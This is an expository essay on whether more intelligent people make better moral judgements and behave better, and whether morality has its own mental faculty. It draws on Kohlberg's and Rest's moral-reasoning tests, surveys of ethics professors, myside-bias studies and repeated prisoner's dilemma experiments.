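# Intelligence and moral competence: whether they go together, and whether morality has a mental faculty of its own

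## What is being asked when intelligence is compared with moral competence?

Moral philosophers and psychologists, and lately artificial intelligence researchers, study how intelligence relates to moral competence. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Moral competence covers judging what is right, being motivated by that judgement, and acting well. Writers often treat two separate questions about them as one. The first is whether more intelligent agents are more morally competent. The second is whether moral thinking depends on a mental faculty of its own or on the same capacities as other thinking.

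The American pragmatists, including John Dewey (1859–1952), held that intelligence and morality developed together. The philosopher Mark Johnson, who works in Dewey's tradition, argues that no moral faculty exists. The best-known position on machines is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal (something it wants for its own sake), however intelligent or unintelligent it is.

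### Judgement, motivation and conduct

A professor of ethics can work through the arguments about eating animals, conclude that it is wrong, and still have beef for dinner. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) describes a questionnaire returned by 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the non-philosophers. Yet 37% of the ethicists reported eating mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. Ethicists and non-philosophers therefore differed by 41 percentage points in opinion but only 8 in what they reported eating, and the differences in reported eating were only marginally significant.

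These figures don't show that any particular ethicist acted against their own views. The 60% and 37% add up to less than 100%, so the ethicists who ate meat could all be people who see nothing wrong with it. Ethicists were also more likely than the other groups to report eating no mammal meat in a typical week (27%, against 20% and 14%). But across all the behaviour in the survey, Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists held stricter views than the others and were no more consistent in living by them.

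The reverse case comes from a novel. Huckleberry Finn, a white boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping Jim escape from his owner, Miss Watson. Huck believes that this is theft from a woman who never did him any harm. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two slave hunters ask about the man on his raft, he tells them the man is white. He is ashamed afterwards. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all of Huck's reasons favour betraying Jim, and that he has only his feeling for his friend to set against them.

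Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. Nomy Arpaly thinks he has come to see Jim as a person, without ever reflecting on it, and so acts for a good reason he could not state. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, rejects both her reading and Bennett's. In the last chapters, Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked up for three weeks as a game, with rats in the cabin and a piece of candlestick in the food, and shows almost no concern. On any of these readings, Huck was right to lie to the slave hunters, but the later chapters make it unclear whether he had a dependable moral competence or did one good deed.

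Cases like these are the reason for splitting moral competence into parts. Moral judgement is working out what is right or wrong in a case, and why. Moral motivation is being moved to act by that judgement, and moral conduct is what an agent does when moral considerations apply. The professor judges well (assuming her conclusion is correct) but behaves badly because her judgement does not move her enough. Huck judges badly, and his judgement moves him enough to get into the canoe, but sympathy overpowers this moral motivation and he behaves well.

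The parts also cannot simply be added up. In Bennett's second example, Heinrich Himmler by his own account felt ordinary sympathy but overcame it to do what he took to be his duty, so stronger moral motivation made his conduct worse.

The meaning of "moral competence" varies a good deal. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Huck meets that definition only if the principles are ours, not his own.

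### Three senses of intelligence

In psychology, "intelligence" usually refers to what IQ tests measure. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Charles Spearman took these correlations as evidence that a single ability contributes to performance on all the tests, and psychologists call the statistical factor that accounts for them the general factor, or *g*. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that *g* is compatible with more specialised talents. A popular model puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with particular abilities on branches below it. Legg and Hutter thought IQ was a poor measure for machines because a score only ranks a person relative to a population.

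Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit anything from a fly to a computer program. After comparing a long list of psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The idea grew out of Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes as a framework for a rational agent that maximises the total reward it can expect from its environment. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave the goal open, so what they define is instrumental intelligence. A doctor and a poisoner with the same knowledge of drugs and the same resourcefulness are equally intelligent by this definition.

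Dewey started from a similar place, but he thought that deliberation could also change the goal. Dewey (1917), in *The Need for A Recovery of Philosophy*, treated knowing as a way of gaining power over the consequences of things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people start to deliberate when a habit or impulse is blocked. Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She wonders whether she can jump it, then looks for a log, and finds that the only one long enough is narrow at the end. Her balance is poor, a fall would injure her badly, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. Looking for a means has taught her what reaching the lake would involve, so she no longer much wants to get there and revises her goal.

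A sceptic will answer that she also had the goal of not getting hurt all along, and merely weighed the two goals against each other. Dewey partly agreed, since anyone who deliberates has to value something without questioning it. But he held that a person can question it on another occasion, and that she does not begin deliberating with the weights already fixed. She decides how much each consideration matters when she sees what it amounts to in the particular case.

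The choice among these senses can settle the question before anyone collects data. Only *g* leaves it wholly to measurement. If intelligence is instrumental, how much of it an agent has implies nothing about the agent's morals. If intelligence is Dewey's reflective problem-solving, then revising one's ends in the light of their consequences is already a large part of moral judgement, and we would expect the two to go together. They still might not, since a swindler may revise his ends after considering only the risk of prison. Dewey tied moral progress to the consequences for everyone, and wanted schools to cultivate sympathy as well as critical inquiry, so he was asking for more than good deliberation.

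A high *g* should at least help people get from premises to conclusions, but that is of limited use when the premises are bad. Bennett's third example is the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who in Bennett's view wrote some first-rate philosophy and held a morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards argued, in an orderly enough way, that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, that God is infinitely excellent, and that any offence against God is therefore infinitely bad. Eternal torment is then exactly the right penalty. But the claim that intelligence and good moral judgement *tend* to go together is about correlation, so one brilliant man with dreadful principles does not refute it.

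### Correlation and what people mistake for it

A correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect straight line). Here are made-up scores for eight people:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQ | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
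| Moral reasoning test | 9 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 16 |

To get *r*, we multiply each person's distances from the average on the two tests and add up the products. We then divide that total by the square root of the product of the two tests' sums of squared distances. With IQ in steps of ten, this gives 42/√(42 × 114), or about 0.61.

Suppose a university admits only E, F, G and H, and a psychologist tests its students. The correlation she finds is 5/√(5 × 41), or about 0.35. The underlying relation is the same in both groups: ten more IQ points go with one more mark on average, and each person scores three marks above or below that line. But the spread of IQ is now too narrow for the trend to stand out against the scatter. Statisticians call this range restriction. It matters for any study of students or professionals, because they have already been selected for ability.

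The psychologist James Rest divided moral competence into four components: sensitivity to moral issues, reasoning, motivation, and implementation. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested whether they are distinct, using records from 385 students in a dental ethics course. The correlations between the measures ran from −0.08 to 0.34, and the study concludes that competence in one component does not predict competence in another. This slightly overstates the result, since a correlation of 0.34 allows some prediction. The correlations may also be low partly because scores in professional schools tend to have a restricted range, as the study notes, and because scoring on the sensitivity test was noisy. Its raters disagreed so much that the researchers had to rescore a sample of 120 portfolios. The result fits Rest's view but doesn't prove that the components are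 as loosely connected in the general population.

Even an accurate correlation answers only one question. It is easy to slide from it to a claim about dependence, identity or common origin.

*Dependence* means that one ability needs the other. Reading print depends on eyesight, yet among people who can all see the page, those with sharper eyes do not understand it better. Moral judgement could likewise need a fair amount of intelligence but show no correlation with it above that level. Two traits can also be correlated when neither depends on the other. In a primary school, children with longer arms spell better because they are older.

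*Identity* would mean that moral judgement is general reasoning applied to moral matters. Intelligence and moral competence might still correlate only modestly, because people could differ in how much they know or care about those matters.

*Common origin* is a historical claim. If intelligence and morality shaped each other's development over time, a process biologists call coevolution, it would not follow that the more intelligent of two people living now is the more moral one. Similarly, French and Romanian both descend from Latin, but many people speak only one of them.

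### The marks of a faculty

A moral faculty would be a mental mechanism, or an organised set of mechanisms, dedicated to moral cognition. How strong a claim it is to say that people have one depends on what else "faculty" is taken to imply. The usual reference point is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 listed nine features of mental modules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of them to an appreciable degree. Four of the nine features matter most for the argument about morality.

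- **Dedicated function.** The mechanism is domain-specific, serving one kind of problem only, as a face-recognition system would. A domain-general capacity such as memory serves many.
- **Innateness.** It develops on an inner timetable that experience triggers but does not teach. The standard example is language, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24, in every culture.
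- **Isolation from other information.** The mechanism cannot draw on what the person knows elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion two equal lines with different arrowheads go on looking unequal to someone who has just measured them.
- **A distinct place in the brain.** The circuitry is fairly compact and does nothing else. A region called the fusiform gyrus is a candidate for faces.

These marks don't always occur together. Brain damage can impair reading and writing in people whose thinking is otherwise normal, which suggests that these skills rely on some specialised machinery, even though children have to learn them. So evidence that people learn their morality would count against an innate moral faculty but not against a dedicated one.

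Researchers also disagree about which mark of modularity is essential. Fodor gave most weight to isolation, and he denied that practical reasoning was modular. *Modularity in Cognition* treats functional specialisation as essential and argues that critics of modularity keep attacking the other items on Fodor's list. A critic who shows that moral judgement draws on everything a person knows has therefore refuted a moral faculty in Fodor's sense, but not the weaker kind that only has to be functionally specialised.

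### Four combinations

Whether there is a moral faculty is a separate question from whether intelligence correlates with moral judgement, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Intelligence and moral judgement correlate | They do not correlate |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a moral faculty** | A dedicated mechanism responds to intended harm, but people need general reasoning to work out who intended what. Compare language: toddlers acquire grammar on much the same schedule, and vocabulary scores still go with IQ. | The mechanism works equally well in quick and slow thinkers. Compare face recognition, which a brain lesion can impair in someone whose thinking is otherwise normal. |
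| **There is no moral faculty** | Moral judgement is ordinary reasoning about one subject. Compare tax returns: nobody believes in a tax faculty, and better reasoners presumably make fewer mistakes. | People absorb the code of those around them, by ordinary learning that nearly everyone can manage. Compare table manners. In Huck's Missouri, bright and dull children alike could learn that slaves were property. |

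Neither a strong correlation nor the lack of one shows whether morality has its own faculty, because a strong correlation fits both the top and bottom rows, and upbringing alone would produce the lack of one. Evidence about the faculty has to come from elsewhere, such as whether an injury can damage moral judgement and spare other thinking, or how early and uniformly children acquire moral judgement.

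The columns here are about judgement. The answer could be different for conduct, even in the same people. Clever people might, for example, reason better about what they owe to others without doing more of it than anyone else.

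## Do more intelligent people make better moral judgements?

To correlate moral judgement with intelligence, psychologists need a way to score it, but moral dilemmas, unlike IQ questions, usually have no agreed right answer. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg (1927–1987), who built on Jean Piaget's work on how children's thinking develops, scored people on the reasons they gave, regardless of their verdicts.

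### Kohlberg's interview and the tests that followed it

In Kohlberg's best-known story, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying, and a druggist is charging far more than Heinz can pay for the one drug that might save her. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, keeps asking why, and assigns the person's reasons to one of six stages. People at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts. The reasons in this table are invented.

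| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison. |
| 2 | It serves one's interests, or is a fair swap | He should, because he needs his wife at home. |
| 3 | A good husband, friend or neighbour would do it | He should, because he loves her. |
| 4 | It upholds the law and the social order | He shouldn't, because nobody would be safe if people stole whenever they had a good excuse. |
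| 5 | It respects the rights and agreements that laws exist to protect | He should, because property law is there to serve people and here it would cost a life. |
| 6 | Anyone could accept the principle, whoever they turned out to be | He should, because the druggist would agree if he might have been the wife. |

Interviews are demanding because people have to think up an argument and then put it into words. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, compare this to recalling your telephone number from ten years ago, which is harder than picking it out of a list of five. Narvaez and Bock (2002) report little Stage 5 reasoning and virtually no Stage 6 reasoning in Kohlberg's interviews. This is awkward for Kohlberg's theory because it defines the lower stages by their distance from the highest.

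James Rest therefore gave people reasons to choose from. In his Defining Issues Test, from the 1970s, a respondent reads six stories, including the one about Heinz, and says what the character in each should do. Each story comes with twelve questions that might bear on the decision, such as whether the community's laws are going to be upheld, or whether it is natural for a loving husband to steal. The respondent rates how important each question is and then ranks the four most important.

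Rest's team sort the questions into three groups. *Personal interests* covers Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3, and *maintaining norms* covers Stage 4. The *postconventional* questions (Stages 5 and 6) appeal to ideals that people can share and debate, and by which they can judge the law itself. In the original scoring, a respondent gets 4 points for ranking a postconventional question first, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Someone who ranks postconventional questions first and fourth on the Heinz story gets 5 points out of 10. If she gets 27 of the 60 points over all six stories, her score is 45%. A later index also reflects how clearly she separates the postconventional questions from the simpler ones in her ratings.

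Kohlberg teased Rest's group that this was alchemy, since they claimed to get gold from ticks on a form. But its advantage is that no interviewer has to interpret anything. Rest and colleagues point out that people Kohlberg interviewed tended to sound like the philosopher John Rawls, whom he admired, while those his critic Carol Gilligan interviewed sounded like feminists.

The German psychologist Georg Lind designed the Moral Competence Test to find out whether people can recognise a good argument against their own position. It has two stories, one about a doctor who helps a dying patient to die. After giving a verdict, the respondent rates arguments on both sides, drawn from all six of Kohlberg's stages. Her score is near 0 if her ratings depend only on which side an argument supports, and near 100 if they depend only on the argument's stage. Rest and colleagues adapted this kind of score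 to their own test but doubted that it measures competence. Someone who consistently preferred the personal-interest questions would also score high, so they read a high score as a sign of a settled outlook.

### Schooling, age and ability

Scores on the Defining Issues Test rise steeply with education. According to Rest and colleagues, education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in large samples that run from junior high school students to people with PhDs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.71. Because these samples span such a wide range of ages and education, the correlation is higher than it would be among, say, the adults of one town, and some of it is due to age.

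Studies that follow the same people avoid part of this difficulty. In a dozen of them, with 755 students, scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and last years of college. If scores follow a bell curve, the average final-year student would outscore about 79% of first-years. College can't explain all of the rise, though, because a ten-year study found gains among people who never went.

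The evidence on intelligence itself is less consistent. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a critical review of research since 1941, criticises many studies for comparing "gifted" pupils with others without making clear whether the gift is for reasoning, school work or music. The gifted group did better in most of these studies. But when Narvaez tested middle-school pupils in 1993, those with high academic ability tended to score higher on Rest's test, but not consistently. In a 1956 study by Shumsky, highly intelligent children outscored average ones on two of four aspects of moral judgement. Older children of average intelligence outscored younger bright ones on the same two aspects, so being older apparently made up for a lower IQ.

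In another study the review describes, Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) tested 129 German children aged 6 to 8, about half of them from enrichment programmes for the gifted. The intelligence test used shapes and patterns, and the moral test used picture stories about everyday misdeeds, such as stealing another child's sweets or refusing to share. The children said how good or bad such an act would feel, and why. Neither the emotions nor the reasons correlated with intelligence, although IQs ranged from 82 to 145.

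This result suggests that bright children do better on other moral tests partly because of their language skills, since both tests here required little language. It can't establish this, because the children were much younger than the readers Rest's test is meant for, who need the reading level of a 12-year-old. It is also easier to know that taking sweets is wrong, which almost every child may be able to do, than to say what a legal system is for.

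### Does the Defining Issues Test measure anything except verbal ability?

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) took up a query raised by the psychologist David Lykken in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* In two independent studies, adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability scored higher on Rest's Defining Issues Test than average pupils their age, and even than college freshmen four or five years older.

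The adolescents' lead on the test of moral reasoning could have reflected either precocious moral thinking or precocious reading. Sanders and colleagues compared verbal ability with several other psychological variables and found that verbal ability appeared to explain the lead. They looked for evidence that the test was distinct from conventional measures of verbal ability and found none. They advised anyone using a test of moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well, to see what the moral test adds.

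Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies, asking what Defining Issues Test scores predict after accounting for verbal ability. According to a summary by Rest and colleagues, the scores still predicted the outcomes that the test's developers use to validate it, including educational level, gains over time, helpful behaviour and political choices. Three of the four reviewers also co-wrote that summary, and Rest had invented the test, so they were hardly neutral. But anyone can check the logic of their argument, which depends on a statistic called the partial correlation.

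Suppose that people who score well on the moral test are also more likely to do something else, such as volunteering. This might be only because verbally able people do better on the test and also volunteer more. The partial correlation estimates how strongly the test and volunteering would still be related among people of equal verbal ability. If *x* is the test, *y* the outcome and *z* verbal ability, the formula is

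r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

In an invented example, the test correlates 0.30 with volunteering and 0.45 with verbal ability, and verbal ability correlates 0.40 with volunteering. The numerator is 0.30 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.12 and the denominator is √(0.7975 × 0.84), or about 0.82, so the partial correlation is about 0.15, about half of the original 0.30. Here verbal ability explains a good deal of the test's correlation with volunteering, as Sanders and colleagues argue, but not all of it, as Thoma and colleagues argue.

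Even the partial correlation of 0.15 might be too high, because a short vocabulary quiz measures verbal ability imperfectly. The verbal ability it misses still contributes to the moral score and looks like moral judgement. If random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the quiz scores, correcting for it lowers the partial correlation to about 0.10.

The adjustment can also remove too much. If a large vocabulary helps people follow arguments about rights, and following those arguments improves their judgement, then holding verbal ability constant removes part of what we want to measure.

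Teaching experiments are better evidence for Rest's side. Rest and colleagues cite a review of more than 50 moral education programmes. Scores rose by 0.41 standard deviations in programmes based on discussing dilemmas, and by 0.09 in the comparison groups. A discussion course is unlikely to raise general verbal ability by nearly that much. But it may teach people which kinds of reasons their teachers admire.

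### Whose morality earns the marks?

That suspicion is part of a wider objection that people score higher on the scales for agreeing with one moral theory and for knowing how educated people talk about it. Kohlberg was easy to criticise on this point because he took Stage 6 from Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Many philosophers reject Rawls's theory, and it would be odd to call them morally immature for that.

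Rest's team responded by widening the top category, called postconventional, so that it covers both Rawls and his libertarian opponent Robert Nozick, as well as communitarians and conservatives. *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?* (Langbert, 2010) argues that Kohlberg and Rest in effect rank Kant and Mill above Hume, Aristotle and Hegel. The wider category partly answers this complaint, because Rest and colleagues now count virtue-based ideals, the kind associated with Aristotle, as acceptable.

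They still exclude Nietzsche, philosophers who think that moral claims merely express approval or disapproval, and anyone who bases morality on knowing God's will. Jonathan Edwards, the brilliant theologian who defended eternal torment, would presumably do badly. Many readers will think he deserves to, but he would lose marks for his premises, and a test that marks premises can't show whether intelligent people *reason* better about morality.

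Politics makes the difficulty worse. Rest and colleagues report that scores typically correlate between 0.40 and 0.65 with political attitudes, with liberals scoring higher. They reply that height and weight are correlated too, and nobody thinks they are the same thing. That is a fair point, but a 1983 experiment by Nicholas Emler and two colleagues is harder to dismiss. Students took the test a second time while pretending to hold different politics, and right-wing students who answered as left-wing radicals raised their scores. They evidently understood the high-scoring questions well enough to pick them out, so their original lower scores had reflected, at least in part, what they believed rather than what they were capable of thinking.

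This weakens some of the evidence offered for the test. The test predicts opinions on abortion and free speech, but so would a questionnaire about liberalism. *Stages of moral judgment development*, an analysis of 55,319 completed tests, found that the order of the stages in the data fits Kohlberg's model well. This is evidence that the stages aren't arbitrary, but the fit would be less surprising if the higher-stage items were also harder to read.

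The vocabulary half of the objection is only partly right. Rest included a few meaningless but grand-sounding questions to catch people who choose by sound. Respondents don't have to put arguments into words themselves, but they do have to understand the ones they read. Rest and colleagues found that scores correlate above 0.60 with comprehension of moral concepts, and it is hard to see how anyone could value an argument they couldn't follow. So the correlation with intelligence probably reflects both some real skill at understanding moral arguments and a preference for a set of related views that educated people are more likely to hold.

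### What intelligent people value

Researchers now mostly study which moral views more intelligent people tend to hold, without ranking those views from lower to higher. In one popular framework, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt compares moral intuitions to the tongue's separate receptors for different tastes. Some people are very sensitive to disrespect for authority, for example, and others hardly notice it.

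Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, ran two studies with 1,320 people in total. Participants took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, and filled in a questionnaire about care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity. GOOD's *A new study found that smarter people tend to care less about moral values* reports that in both studies, people with higher ability supported all six less strongly.

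The evidence doesn't establish that intelligence makes people amoral. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* notes that the data can't show which way the influence runs, and that the values are all self-reported. Able people may also be less likely to agree strongly with sweeping statements, which would lower all six scores even if they care about the same things as other people.

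A survey of over 15,000 Australian adults seems to show the opposite. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that more intelligent people were more likely to endorse benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less likely to value tradition, conformity and security. The two findings might be compatible if the Australian survey measured how important each value was to people relative to their other values. For example, if Ann rates both care and authority at 5, while Beth rates care at 4 and authority at 2, Beth supports both less than Ann does, but only Beth puts care ahead of authority.

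We need a moral theory to tell whether either finding shows better or worse judgement. If purity and obedience are poor guides to what is right, caring less about them is an improvement, but caring less about other people's suffering is not.

Education complicates these results, as it did the earlier ones. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes research in which people with higher childhood intelligence scores held more socially progressive attitudes as adults. The link depended heavily on whether they had gone to college. It is more plausible that able students quickly adopt the outlook of their college than that intelligence leads people to these views by reasoning alone. If reasoning alone were responsible, we would expect a stronger link than was found among people who did not go to college.

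Intelligent people do not converge on one of the main philosophical theories either. Psychologists often use dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others, and classify willingness to do so as a consequentialist judgement, one based on an act's outcomes. Earlier work had linked such answers to how much people engage in deliberate thinking. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested cognitive ability itself in three studies and found it unrelated to these answers. Consequentialists and followers of Kant would disagree about whether the sacrificial answer shows better judgement.

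### Reasoning for one's own side

Going easier on your own side is a fault of judgement on almost any moral theory. Psychologists call this myside bias, the tendency to look for, produce and assess evidence in ways that favour what you already think. People can show it whatever opinion they start from, so measuring it is a less partisan test of judgement than Rest's.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West told some American students that a German car was unusually likely to kill people in other vehicles, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They gave other students equivalent figures about an American car and asked whether Germany should ban it. The students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with high scores on the college entrance test favoured their own country about as much as the other students did. In 2013, Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed a range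 of such experiments and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

*Intelligence and Moral Development* presents Stanovich's explanation that good thinking also needs "mindware", his term for the rules and habits of thought that people have to learn. A clever person who has never learned to check how common a disease is will misread a positive test result. The moral equivalent might be the habit of asking how things look to the other person. The review describes Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a member of staff for trying to search his bag. He was sure that she would take the irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother he kept in it. His peers in a discussion group understood why he was upset, but pointed out that she was only following the rules on contraband and had given him no reason to think she would take the photographs.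 Mac didn't need a higher IQ to see this, only someone to make him consider her side.

The results on myside bias come mostly from university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, and this could have hidden a benefit of intelligence. Any such benefit would have to be modest, however, if the brightest students in those samples were about as partisan as the others.

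## Do more intelligent people behave better?

Even if intelligence improves moral judgement, this can improve conduct only to the extent that people act on their judgements. The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed the research on whether they do in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). He contrasted the view that needs and impulses drive moral action and reasoning matters little with the view, shared by Kohlberg, that moral action is essentially rational. In 10 of the 15 studies of delinquency that Blasi selected, delinquent adolescents were at a lower stage of moral reasoning than other adolescents. He concluded that the evidence overall seemed to favour the rational view, but with qualifications that varied with the kind of conduct.

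*Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) extended Blasi's collection to 151 studies spanning 71 years. Moral reasoning correlated with altruism, resistance to conformity and real-life conduct at a little over 0.20, and less strongly with honesty. If reasoning and conduct both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means that 56% of people in the upper half for reasoning are also in the upper half for conduct, compared with 44% of those in the lower half. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect medium rather than low, and think it justifies teaching moral reasoning to improve behaviour. But the correlation alone doesn't show that such teaching would work, since a stable home, for example, might improve both reasoning and behaviour.

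Because moral reasoning correlates only 0.20 with conduct, intelligence can have little effect on conduct by improving moral reasoning. Suppose that intelligence correlates 0.40 with moral reasoning and influences conduct only by improving it. Its correlation with conduct should then be 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08, and a researcher would need about 1,200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So a small study that finds no relation provides almost no evidence, and a large correlation between intelligence and good conduct would have to come about in some other way.

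Measuring motivation as well does not fully explain how people behave. Moral identity is psychologists' term for how central being a good person is to someone's sense of who they are. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled the research and found that people with a stronger moral identity behave somewhat better, but that moral identity predicted moral action no better than other psychological measures did.

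### Ethics professors and their colleagues

All professors have had to be good at academic work, so comparing ethicists with their colleagues holds general ability roughly constant and tests whether long practice in moral reasoning improves conduct.

The questionnaire that produced the figures on eating meat covered eight issues, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, keeping in touch with one's mother, and answering students' e-mails (Schwitzgebel and Rust, *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, 2014). *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that ethicists did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any of the eight. Compared with the other groups, ethicists' behaviour matched their stated views most closely on voting and least closely on charity.

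Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some of these answers, for instance by sending the professors e-mails that appeared to come from students. BioEdge reports that ethicists answered 62% of the e-mails and non-philosophers 58%, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' e-mails answered about 64% of the test e-mails. Spam filters may explain some of the missing replies, but people's reports of their own good conduct need checking.

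Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 German-speaking professors, as described in Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on most issues. The exception was eating meat, which they condemned more strongly and reported doing less often. Philosophers have perhaps argued harder for changing everyday behavior on this issue than on any other.

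Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see their findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning does much to change people's moral opinions and, through them, their behaviour. Another possible explanation is that people who find it hard to do the right thing may be drawn to ethics, and studying it may have brought them up to the average. A survey that compares groups at a single time cannot rule this out. Much of an ethicist's work also concerns questions such as what makes a promise binding, which have little bearing on everyday decisions such as whether to ring one's mother. Still, the results do rule out the possibility that people who reason about morality for a living behave much better than others in everyday life.

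### When it pays to cooperate

Economists study conduct by watching what people do with real money, most often in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are a standard example.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, partner gets 3 | You get 0, partner gets 5 |
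| **You defect** | You get 5, partner gets 0 | You get 1, partner gets 1 |

You do better by defecting whether your partner cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). A selfish player who understands the game and plays it only once will therefore defect. But two such players get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this. Call the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner *T* (5 in the table), the payoff for mutual cooperation *R* (3), and the payoff for mutual defection *P* (1). After each round, the game continues with probability δ. Your partner cooperates until you defect once, and then defects for ever, a strategy called grim trigger. If you always cooperate, you can expect

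R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If you defect now, you get *T* once and *P* in every later round, so you can expect

T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

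Economists call δ the discount factor because it can also represent patience. Someone who values next week's payoff at only 40% of today's will defect even if the game is certain to continue. A patient egoist and a kind person may therefore behave the same way in a repeated game, and an experimenter has to change the incentives to tell them apart.

### Groups sorted by intelligence

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, pooled repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at many universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. But Jones did not have the players' own scores, and students at selective universities differ from others in more than ability. They may, for example, be richer or more likely to know their partners.

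Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos avoided this problem by testing people individually and then sorting them into groups. They published the full study as *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), and their working paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), describes the main experiment. The experiment involved 130 volunteers at the University of Warwick. On the first day, they had 30 seconds to complete each of 30 patterns of shapes. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played in one room and the rest in another. Nobody told them how the groups had been formed.

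The players met a series of anonymous partners, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 48 points (about 19 pence), and mutual defection earned each 25. A player who exploited a partner earned 50, and the partner got 12. The temptation to defect was only 2 points, so the threshold was 2/25, or 0.08.

The two groups' cooperation rates did not differ significantly over about the first 20 rounds, but then the high scorers moved towards almost full cooperation while the low scorers' rate declined. Over the whole session, high scorers cooperated in nearly 80% of the opening rounds with a new partner, and low scorers in just over 50%. Proto and colleagues estimated that about a third of players in each group began by always defecting. By the last five games, more than half of the low scorers were doing so, and practically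 none of the high scorers. The low scorers earned little more than half as much as the high scorers, partly because they completed fewer rounds.

### Moral concern or foresight?

The more intelligent players did not cooperate more from the first round, although they should have done so if they were kinder. In the 2019 article, Proto and colleagues also sorted people by agreeableness and by conscientiousness, the traits one might expect to matter most, and found that both raised cooperation only for a time. In *How clever people help societies work together better*, they attribute the effect of intelligence to "insightful self-interest", meaning that intelligent players learn faster what their choices will lead to.

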